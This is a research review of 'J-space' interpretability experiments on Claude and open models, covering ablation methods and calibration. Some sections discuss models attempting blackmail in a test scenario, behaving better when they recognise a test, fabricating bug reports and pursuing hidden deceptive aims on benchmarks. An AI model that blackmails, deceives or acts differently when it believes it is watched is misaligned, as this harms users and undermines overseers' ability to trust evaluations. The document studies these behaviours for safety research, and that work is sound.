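Nanda still expects part of the effect to be real, because the unablated model never attempted blackmail, even in responses that didn't mention a test. A rough calculation supports this. About 52 of the 180 responses without ablation did not call the scenario a test, compared with about 175 with ablation. If all 13 blackmail attempts were among those 175, the rate was 7.4%. At that rate, we would expect about four attempts among the 52, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. The missing words therefore probably don't explain the whole effect. The calculation isn't decisive, because the 52 responses may have come mostly from prompts that were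 less likely to elicit blackmail.

On either account, recognising the test contributed to the model's behaviour. The accounts differ on whether it did so silently or through the written reasoning. One could test this by banning words that express recognition of the test from the model's output while leaving its activations alone. If blackmail attempts rose just as much, the effect would probably run through the written reasoning.

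On the same scenario, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed a single SAE feature that seems to detect fabricated content, and the number of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50. The feature's direction came from a separately trained dictionary, which is useful, but in this case they report only what the model said, not whether it attempted blackmail.

The other result comes from audit transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers used a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a network that turns an activation into a written description, to look for moments when the model seemed to recognise a test without saying so. The NLA flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. A simple J-lens score for test-related words ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one about 85% of the time. Test-related words can therefore be active when the model doesn't mention a test, which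 is hard to explain if they represent only an intention to speak. But this is only an association, and Nanda gives it limited weight because both methods rely on the structure of the model's embedding space.

The drop to 3% could also understate how much test awareness contributes to good conduct. In *Pranav Viswanath's Shortform*, a forum note, Viswanath split concept vectors into parts inside and outside the J-space and injected each part into a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The model reported the part inside and denied noticing the part outside, but an NLA detected the outside part, and Viswanath reports that this part also steered the model's behaviour. If Sonnet 4.5 also represents test awareness partly outside the J-space, the ablation left some of it in place, and its full contribution could be larger than 7 percentage points.

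### Honesty training

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, then changing what it would say when asked to reflect should change how it acts even when it isn't asked to reflect. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction in the honesty experiment, using a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

Researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, stopped it partway through each one, and asked a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Haiku answered using 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company's models should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained Haiku to produce the same answers without them. The training did not reward honest conduct on the tasks themselves, and the later tests did not ask the model to reflect.

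One of these tests, the fabrication benchmark, has 27 transcripts in which an agent has failed to find a software bug and has planted one instead. The model takes over and writes a short progress report, scoring 0 if it admits the fabrication and 1 if it presents the bug as real. The deception benchmark has 100 role-plays in which the model's instructions hide a deceptive aim, such as having a legal assistant exaggerate risks so that clients pay more. The model scores 1 if it pursues the aim, 0 if it refuses and tells the user, and 0.5 if it does neither.

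The researchers compared J-lens readouts before and after training to find the words that had become more active and kept those related to ethics and reflection, such as "ethical" and "truth". They then removed the vectors for these words from both the trained and the untrained model, 176 vectors on the fabrication benchmark and 63 on the deception benchmark.

| Average dishonesty score | Untrained | Untrained, ablated | Trained | Trained, ablated |
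|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication benchmark | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deception benchmark | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The untrained model helps separate two explanations for the trained model's rise from 0.07 to 0.22 on the fabrication benchmark after ablation. The training might work through the ablated concepts, or any model might write less honest reports after losing 176 directions. The untrained model lost the same directions and its score did not change, although it had plenty of room to get worse.

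With the vectors in place, the trained model's fabrication score was 0.18 lower than the untrained model's. With the vectors removed, the difference was only 0.03, which suggests that about five sixths of the improvement from training depends on the removed concepts.

On the deception benchmark, the same calculation gives a benefit of 0.33 with the vectors and 0.25 without them, so ablation removed only about a quarter of it. Ablation raised the trained model's score by 0.18, but it also raised the untrained model's score by 0.10. Without the untrained model for comparison, the concepts would have seemed to account for more than half of the improvement. The untrained model's score rose either because the ablation did some general damage or because the model was already using some of these concepts to resist the deceptive instructions.

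The deception result also depends on how change is measured. In absolute terms, ablation raised the trained model's score by 0.08 more than the untrained model's. In relative terms, it more than quadrupled the trained model's score and raised the untrained model's by about a quarter. The fabrication result doesn't depend on the measure, because a change of zero is zero in both absolute and relative terms.

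The comparison has a weakness even on the fabrication benchmark. The researchers chose these words because training had made them more active, so removing the same directions from both models probably subtracted more from the trained model than from the untrained one. That larger change may have done more general harm. A matched-norm control on the trained model would have addressed this.

An objection like Nanda's could apply here. Most of the improvement on the fabrication benchmark came from the model openly admitting fabrications that its reports had previously made clear only to a careful reader. Removing vectors for words like "honestly" might make an open admission harder to phrase without weakening the model's disposition to make one.

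Subject to those doubts, the implanted concepts were necessary for most of the improvement on the fabrication benchmark and contributed to the improvement on the deception benchmark. The experiment does not suggest that they are necessary for honesty in general, because the untrained model was exactly as honest in its progress reports without them.

Dehaene and Naccache write that the training reshapes the contents of the J-space "specifically and directly". The fabrication result fits that description better than the deception result, in which about three quarters of the benefit survived the ablation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the surviving benefit depends on J-space concepts missing from their word list, or on changes that the J-lens doesn't capture.

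Nanda likes the training method but considers it little evidence for the paper's main claims, because many theories of how language models work could have inspired it. That seems right about the improvement itself, but the ablation is more specific evidence. If training had simply taught the model a habit of candour, we would have less reason to expect ablating these particular vectors to remove it.

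### Reports of experience

When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, a language model often writes as if it had experiences. It is hard to know whether this writing describes anything inside the model or only imitates how people write. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this writing depends on the J-space.

The researchers used the same procedure as for the fourteen tasks, but only in layers 38–54, the first third of the workspace. The score averaged three automated graders' verdicts on whether each response used experiential language. It fell sharply on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though the test did not work on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The ablated models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in a detached, mechanical way.

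Matched-norm controls left the score near its normal level. On Sonnet 4.5, the researchers took some control directions from SAE features and from the model's activations on unrelated text. They chose the ones that aligned best with the current activation, so these controls removed things the model was representing at that moment.

The J-space content during the unablated narrations gives some idea of what the ablation removed. Across positions and layers, "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens words 58% of the time, "thoughts" 23%, "feeling" 17% and "conscious" 7%. The ablation may therefore simply have removed the vocabulary the graders were looking for. Two details of the procedure count against this explanation. The ablation spares the vectors for the ten most likely next words, and it covers early workspace layers, where removing a country's vector hardly affected the model's ability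 to name the country.

The attention-head experiment described earlier supports the same conclusion. Removing the heads that copy J-space content produced about a third of the drop in experiential language, while removing random heads had almost no effect. The researchers chose these heads for how they handle J-lens vectors in general, not for any connection with words about feelings.

The J-space therefore seems necessary for much of the experiential language in these reports. The researchers also checked whether the effect was specific to the model's descriptions of itself.

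| Prompt | Effect of the ablation |
|---|---|
| Narrate your stream of consciousness | Large drop in experiential language |
| Answer direct questions about your experience | Smaller drop, but still larger than under the controls |
| Describe the experience of another person, such as someone waiting by the phone for bad news | A collapse like the one in the stream-of-consciousness reports |
| Write a short story | Less experiential language, with only slightly lower quality |

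The effect extended beyond self-report. The ablated model's description of another person was still detailed but read more like a log of events. The story results make it unlikely that the model had just become a worse writer.

The ablation can show only a limited amount about introspection, because it changed the model's description of an imagined person by the phone in the same way as the model's description of its own experience. The model has no access to an imagined person's inner state, so the change in its self-description does not show that it normally consults an inner state of its own, or that the ablation cut off its access to one. A simpler explanation for both changes is that the J-space holds concepts such as thinking and feeling, which the model needs to write vividly about anyone's experience. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the effect is so general because the contents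 of the J-space are only weakly tied to the point of view of the Assistant, the character that the model plays in conversation.

The model might still be reporting on itself in some of these responses, but the experiment gives no particular reason to think so. The injected-thought experiment described earlier is better evidence of introspection because the researchers know which concept they added and can check whether the model names it.

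Dehaene and Naccache see a partial analogy between the model's narration and the human stream of consciousness, and note that the ablation disrupts this narration. They acknowledge that such text is hard to evaluate objectively. They doubt that ablating the J-space could produce anything like sleep or coma, because the model lacks the brain mechanisms that control wakefulness.

Butlin and colleagues are highly uncertain whether language models have subjective experience. They suggest that having a concept in the J-space may be like thinking about it, and point out that merely thinking something is bad doesn't feel bad. On that view, finding "feeling" in the J-space shows that the model is representing the idea of feeling, which one would expect of any system writing about the subject. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences.

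### Replications on other models

The three tests used Anthropic's own models, whose weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat the tests exactly. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They did not try to reproduce the three tests, but their results give some evidence about how reliable the lens is on models other than Anthropic's.

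Swapping J-lens vectors only weakly changed what Qwen reported thinking of. The experiments in which a concept passes from one language to another replicated well, but those on planned rhymes and mental arithmetic did not. Nanda thinks mistakes in the replication or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain these failures. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, perhaps because the questions were too easy and used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The title of another forum post, *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, reports a failure on a far older and smaller model, which is weak evidence about models like Sonnet 4.5.

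Nanda's group also found a case where ablation and steering disagreed. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", which appeared in the J-lens readout when the model read an ambiguous sentence, such as a pun. Steering the activations away from these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise puns, rhymes and wordplay in a few hand-picked prompts, but ablating the tokens had little effect. Ablation may have left part of the concept behind. However, the group also used the strongest steering at which Qwen still wrote coherently, and steering that strong could have interfered with the model in other ways. The steering result is therefore weaker evidence that Qwen needs these concepts than a successful ablation would have been.

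## How to set the bands again for a smaller or larger model

Repeating the light, medium and heavy ablations on another model requires choosing the layers again. Copying the layer numbers fails if the new model has more or fewer layers, and converting them to percentages of depth assumes that all models do the same processing at the same relative depth. Coefficients are also hard to copy, because one that barely affects one model can make another write nonsense.

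### Why settings do not carry over

A band from 38% to 54% of the depth covers about 6 layers of a 32-layer model and about 14 layers of an 80-layer model. The larger model runs more than twice as many layers without the removed concepts, so the same percentages may be a stronger ablation. The effect also depends on whether the program ablates every layer in the band or only a sample. If it skips two layers out of three, one skipped layer can write a concept back and the next can read it before the program removes it again.

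Abstract content may also first appear at a different relative depth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* raises the possibility that this content needs a certain amount of processing to form. If that takes about 12 layers in any model, the content would first appear 38% of the way through a 32-layer model but 15% of the way through an 80-layer one.

The length of activations varies considerably with depth and between model families, so a fixed coefficient could be negligible at one layer or in one model and overwhelming in another (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*).

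Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, computed concept directions in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, they subtracted the average activation on neutral text from the average on text about the concept. The direction's length was 12% to 27% of the activation's, depending on the model, with no steady relation to model size. A coefficient of 1 was therefore more than twice as strong, relative to the activation, in some models as in others.

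Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, report a much larger gap between two models of similar size. They steered the models towards emotions such as awe and horror by adding SAE feature directions, with coefficients of 8 to 14 on Llama-3.1-8B and 200 to 1,200 on Gemma-2-9B. They attribute the gap mainly to a difference in convention, since every feature direction in the Gemma SAE has a length of 1, while the lengths in the Llama SAE range from 0.87 to 2.14.

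That convention can explain very little of the gap. Presa and de Oliveira's formula divides each direction by its length before multiplying it by the coefficient, so the added vector's length equals the coefficient in both models. Even without that division, a coefficient of 14 and a direction of length 2.14 would give a vector of length about 30, far short of 200. The gap is more likely due to Gemma's activations being much longer than Llama's. If so, the two interventions may have been closer in strength, relative to each model's activations, than the coefficients suggest.

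Projecting out a direction avoids this problem, because the amount removed grows with the activation. If every entry of an activation is ten times as large, its projection on "spider" is too, so the ablation removes the same share. Differences in length therefore matter for steering and matched-norm controls, but they don't directly affect the bands. Model size can still change how much of the activation the ten strongest J-lens vectors account for, and how well the rest of the model makes up for their loss. A model with more backups would need a wider band before it failed the same task.

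### What happened on Haiku 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues had these difficulties with Haiku 4.5, the smallest model they studied. In the experiment on reports of experience, the larger models still wrote fluently after the ablation, but Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its descriptions of experience changed noticeably. The experiment therefore could not test whether those descriptions depended on Haiku 4.5's J-space.

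Haiku seems to use J-lens vectors, since both the swaps on two-step questions and the ablations in the honesty experiment changed its answers. The honesty experiment also shows that the number of vectors ablated is a poor measure of an ablation's strength. Haiku could still write progress reports after losing 176 chosen vectors, but it could not write coherently after losing the ten strongest at each position. Most of the 176 were probably close to inactive at any given position, so ablating them removed little.

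Haiku's incoherence has several possible explanations. The ten strongest vectors may account for more of what Haiku represents at each position than they do in a larger model. Haiku may have fewer backup mechanisms. The J-lens vectors may also match Haiku's own directions less well, so that removing them damages unrelated features.

Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the workspace changes with model size. Smaller models might have one that is equally rich, proportionally smaller or less reliable, or they might have none. One result weakly suggests that the workspace is less reliable in smaller models. When told to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, larger models tended to show the concept in the J-lens readout more often. But smaller models may simply be worse at following such an instruction.

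### Three meanings of equal strength

Ablations of two models can be equally strong in the sense that they cover the same relative depth, change the activations by the same proportion, or have the same measured effect. An experiment that matches one of these may not match the others.

Matching relative depth takes no extra work, and because it leaves no setting to adjust, nobody can tune it to get a desired result. It also has some empirical support. Wu and colleagues searched for the best layer to steer in each of the five Qwen3 models and found it at about 80% of the depth in all five. However, these models belong to one family, and the best place to steer the output may be unrelated to where abstract content begins. The difference in the number of layers is another reason not to rely on percentages alone.

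The second option is to match the relative perturbation across models, which is the length of the change divided by the length of the activation. This corrects for differences in activation length, and the researcher can use the same ratio to set the size of a matched-norm control. Xenos and colleagues use this ratio for steering and recalculate it at every token.

Wu and colleagues found that equal perturbations can still have very different effects. They first steered each model at two thirds of its depth with a vector as long as the activation. A concept passed if steering towards it made its words more likely relative to those of a control concept, steering towards the control concept did the reverse, and steering in random directions did not have the effect. They then repeated the test with a layer and strength chosen for each model using separate concepts.

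| Share of concepts that passed | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same relative depth and perturbation | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Layer and strength chosen for each model | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

In the first row, the relative depth and relative perturbation were the same for every model, yet the pass rate varied from 25% to 88%. A vector as long as the activation is a very strong intervention. The effect of steering peaked at lower strengths and then declined, so some models may have been further past their peak than others. The second row may be steadier partly because it is based on more concepts (24) than the first.

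Poorly matched settings can also create a false trend. With unscaled coefficients and a fixed layer, Wu and colleagues saw the effect of steering grow steadily with model size. Correcting the unit, the outcome measure, or the choice of layer and strength was enough to remove the trend. With settings chosen for each model, the estimated effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), which is compatible with either no trend or a moderate increase.

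A further problem with ablations is that the researcher can't set the size of the perturbation directly. Projecting out ten directions removes whatever the activation contains along them, which may be 10% of its length in one model and 30% in another. Matching the perturbation sizes would mean removing a different number of directions or only part of each projection.

The third option, matching the measured effect, accounts for depth, activation length and redundancy together, so the researcher doesn't need to know how much each contributes. But it can hide a real difference between models. If, for example, one model needs four times as much disruption as another before it fails the same questions, calling the two ablations equally strong obscures this. For some models, such as Haiku 4.5 on reports of experience, there may be no setting that has the intended effect without ruining the output.

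In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined the second and third options. They made reasoning models safer by adding a learned direction once, near the start of the written reasoning. They used a coefficient of 1 for a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters, 8 for a Qwen-based model with 1.5 billion and 12 for a Qwen-based model with 7 billion.

They had set the first of these coefficients in a pilot study. For the other two models, they measured how each coefficient on a preset list changed the probability of prewritten safe and unsafe responses. They chose the coefficient that most reduced the probability of the unsafe responses relative to the safe ones, subject to two limits. The added vector could be at most 55% as long as the average activation, and the average negative log-probability of the safe responses could rise by at most 2.5%.

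In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) trained three models on facts that were new to them, which made the models worse at recalling facts they already knew. They then looked for SAE features that could restore some of the lost answers. They first tested every candidate feature at a strength of 0.4 times the average activation length in the model's middle layer, using the same 0.4 for all three models. For each model, they kept the 40 features that improved accuracy most and searched for the best strength for each one. The search can't correct a poor starting strength for features that fail the first test, as a feature that helps at 0.1 but does harm at 0.4 would.

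### Computing the directions and finding the layers

None of these studies gives a rule for moving a banded ablation from one model to another, so the procedure below combines methods from several of them. The example sets bands for two models, one with 32 layers and one with 80, and all the figures for them are invented.

The researcher first computes new J-lens vectors for each model, since a direction in one model's activations has no meaning in another's. Gurnee and colleagues have released code for this and the prompts from their main experiments. The method needs one backward pass per prompt for each entry of the activation, so a model whose activations have 8,192 entries needs twice as many passes as one with 4,096, and each pass usually takes longer.

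Just before the unembedding matrix, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* includes these weights in the unembedding matrix. For example, if the weights are 2 and 0.5 and the row for "spider" is (1, 4), the effective row is (2, 2). Without the weights, the vector for "spider" would point in a noticeably different direction.

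The researcher also has to choose the layer at which to stop measuring a nudge's effect. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. For a new model, the researcher can compute the vectors with and without the last layer and compare how well they recover known intermediate concepts, such as "spider" in the question about legs.

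The concepts in the positive control should be single tokens in the new model's vocabulary. On 126 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, the J-lens became much worse at finding the intermediate concept as its name grew from one token to four. If the positive control included many such names, the ablation would seem too weak only because the J-lens had no proper vector for those concepts.

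Next, the researcher finds each model's workspace layers from its own readouts, using measurements such as how peaked the readouts are and how long the top word persists. Gurnee and colleagues report two further signs that could help, one of which is how often the J-lens and the logit lens have the same top word. In Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses almost never agreed before the workspace began, agreed increasingly often in the workspace's later layers, and nearly always agreed after it ended.

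The second sign comes from the model's weights alone, so it can't be an artifact of the lens. Around the start of the workspace, some attention heads are unusually well aligned with the directions that MLP neurons write to the residual stream. The effect is moderate and fades soon afterwards.

Suppose these measurements put the workspace at layers 14 to 28 of the smaller model and layers 26 to 73 of the larger one. Sonnet's percentages would have given layers 12 to 29 for the smaller model and layers 30 to 74 for the larger one. The ablation would have started two layers too early in the smaller model, where the J-lens vectors are mostly noise, and four layers too late in the larger one.

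### Choosing the number of directions and the bands

Gurnee and colleagues removed ten J-lens vectors at each position, which is 40% of the 25 or so they found typically active. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) repeats the limit of 25 in its definition of the J-space, but the figure may not suit every model. Researchers can measure it for a given model by rebuilding activations from a growing number of J-lens vectors, stopping when another vector improves the match no more than a random direction would.

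Suppose this gives 15 active vectors for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one. Removing 10 would take away two thirds of the smaller model's vectors but only one third of the larger model's. Removing 40%, as in Sonnet, means removing 6 from the smaller model and 12 from the larger one. Within each model, the number removed should be the same for every band, so that the bands differ only in their layers.

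The researcher should also record the relative perturbation at each layer, to compare the models and to set the size of the controls. This ratio of lengths is easy to confuse with a share of variance, which is based on squared lengths. A component that accounts for 10% of an activation's squared length is about 32% as long as the activation.

The researcher now tries bands of different widths on calibration prompts, measuring accuracy on two-step questions and agreement with the unablated model on ordinary text. In this example, every band starts at the workspace's first layer and extends towards the output, because ablating later layers is more likely to make the text incoherent.

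| Model | Layers ablated | Accuracy on two-step questions | Same top prediction on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers | None | 80% | 100% |
| 32 layers | 14–16 | 62% | 95% |
| 32 layers | 14–19 | 35% | 90% |
| 32 layers | 14–22 | 14% | 83% |
| 32 layers | 14–25 | 5% | 71% |
| 80 layers | None | 96% | 100% |
| 80 layers | 26–34 | 90% | 98% |
| 80 layers | 26–43 | 71% | 96% |
| 80 layers | 26–52 | 40% | 93% |
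| 80 layers | 26–61 | 18% | 90% |
| 80 layers | 26–70 | 7% | 86% |

Before looking at these results, the researcher sets a target for each band. Light ablation should leave about three quarters of the model's normal accuracy on two-step questions, medium ablation about two fifths, and heavy ablation no more than a tenth. In every band, the model's top prediction on ordinary text must stay the same at 85% or more of positions.

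For the 80-layer model, these rules give layers 26–43 for light ablation, 26–52 for medium and 26–70 for heavy. For the 32-layer model, they give layers 14–16 for light and 14–19 for medium. Heavy ablation would need layers 14–25, but ablating those lowers agreement on ordinary text to 71%. This model therefore has no acceptable heavy band, and the researcher should report that instead of relaxing the limit. Without a heavy band, the researcher also lacks the best evidence that a task doesn't need the J-space, which is that the model can still do the task under heavy ablation.

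The two medium bands have similar measured effects, but one covers 6 layers, from 44% to 59% of the depth, while the other covers 27 layers, from 33% to 65%.

If even a wide band has little effect on two-step questions, the problem may be the directions rather than the strength. Zhang and colleagues found such a case when they compared positions in the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning. A direction trained at the fourth token barely improved safety when applied there, but one trained at the third token worked well at the fourth, so the poor result came from the direction rather than the position. It therefore makes sense to check a new model's J-lens vectors on known intermediate concepts before widening the band.

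### Controls and the final test

Each band needs its own controls, since general damage probably grows with the number of layers. Removing random directions helps check that the procedure itself is harmless, but the main control should be a matched-norm change at the same layers and positions as the ablation.

In the experiment on reports of experience, Gurnee and colleagues took some of their control directions from the model's activations on unrelated text. In one variant, they first removed the 16 strongest J-lens components from each of these directions, so that ablating it would remove little of the J-space.

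Suppose a control of this kind, applied in each model's medium band, lowers accuracy on two-step questions from 80% to 66% in the 32-layer model and from 96% to 90% in the 80-layer model. The actual ablations lowered it to 35% and 40%, respectively. General damage could therefore account for 14 of the 45 percentage points lost in the smaller model and 6 of the 56 lost in the larger one, so the researcher should be more cautious in attributing the smaller model's failures to the J-space.

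After these checks, the researcher fixes the choice of layers and the number of directions, then runs all the tasks on new prompts. These should include new two-step questions and new ordinary text, because a band that barely met the limits on the calibration prompts may fail them on others. Many of Raj's steering interventions failed this way under the strictest limit.

The replication by Nanda's group on Qwen 3.6 27B gives little guidance on how wide the bands should be in that model. The group's wordplay ablation removed the vectors for a few chosen Chinese tokens, a much narrower intervention than removing the strongest vectors at every position across a band.

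### Is the calibration circular?

The procedure selects bands because they make the model fail two-step questions, so those failures can't also be evidence that the questions depend on the J-space. A researcher could widen a band of random changes until the model failed the same questions, and those failures would prove nothing about the directions involved.

That dependence needs separate evidence, which swaps can provide. If replacing "spider" with "ant" makes the new model answer "6", and similar swaps give the implied answers to many other questions, general damage is a very unlikely explanation. Without such results, the two-step questions are not a valid positive control for that model. On Qwen 3.6 27B, for instance, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so a researcher would want clearer evidence that Qwen uses the intermediate concept before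 calibrating bands on these questions.

Calibrating the bands does not determine how the model will do on other tasks. It might still write sonnets, or it might fail to judge grammar correctly. Results on these tasks can therefore serve as tests, while results on the calibration tasks can't, because the bands were chosen to produce them.

The results on other tasks could still be misleading if two-step questions and sonnets are both fragile, so that any serious damage ruins them before it affects simpler tasks. A matched-norm control may miss this if it does less damage overall than the ablation. To match the effect instead, the researcher would strengthen a random disturbance until accuracy on two-step questions fell as far as it did under medium ablation, then run the other tasks. If exactly the same tasks failed, the pattern would probably reflect how fragile the tasks are. If the model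 could still write sonnets, the original failure would be better evidence that writing them requires the J-space.

Choosing the strength on the same prompts used for the final result is a different kind of circularity. Xenos and colleagues selected two settings of their method by cross-validation, which tests each choice on prompts that did not influence it. But they then tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the highest score. If all eleven strengths had a true score of 60, and each measured score had an independent random error of about 3 points, the highest measured score would be about 65 on average. They chose strengths for the competing methods in the same way, so their comparison between methods is more reliable than the scores themselves.

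Zhang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by calibrating on one measure and testing on another, so a coefficient could do well on the first and still fail on the second. They chose the coefficients using the probabilities of prewritten responses, then judged the responses the models generated to harmful requests, including a set from a separate source.
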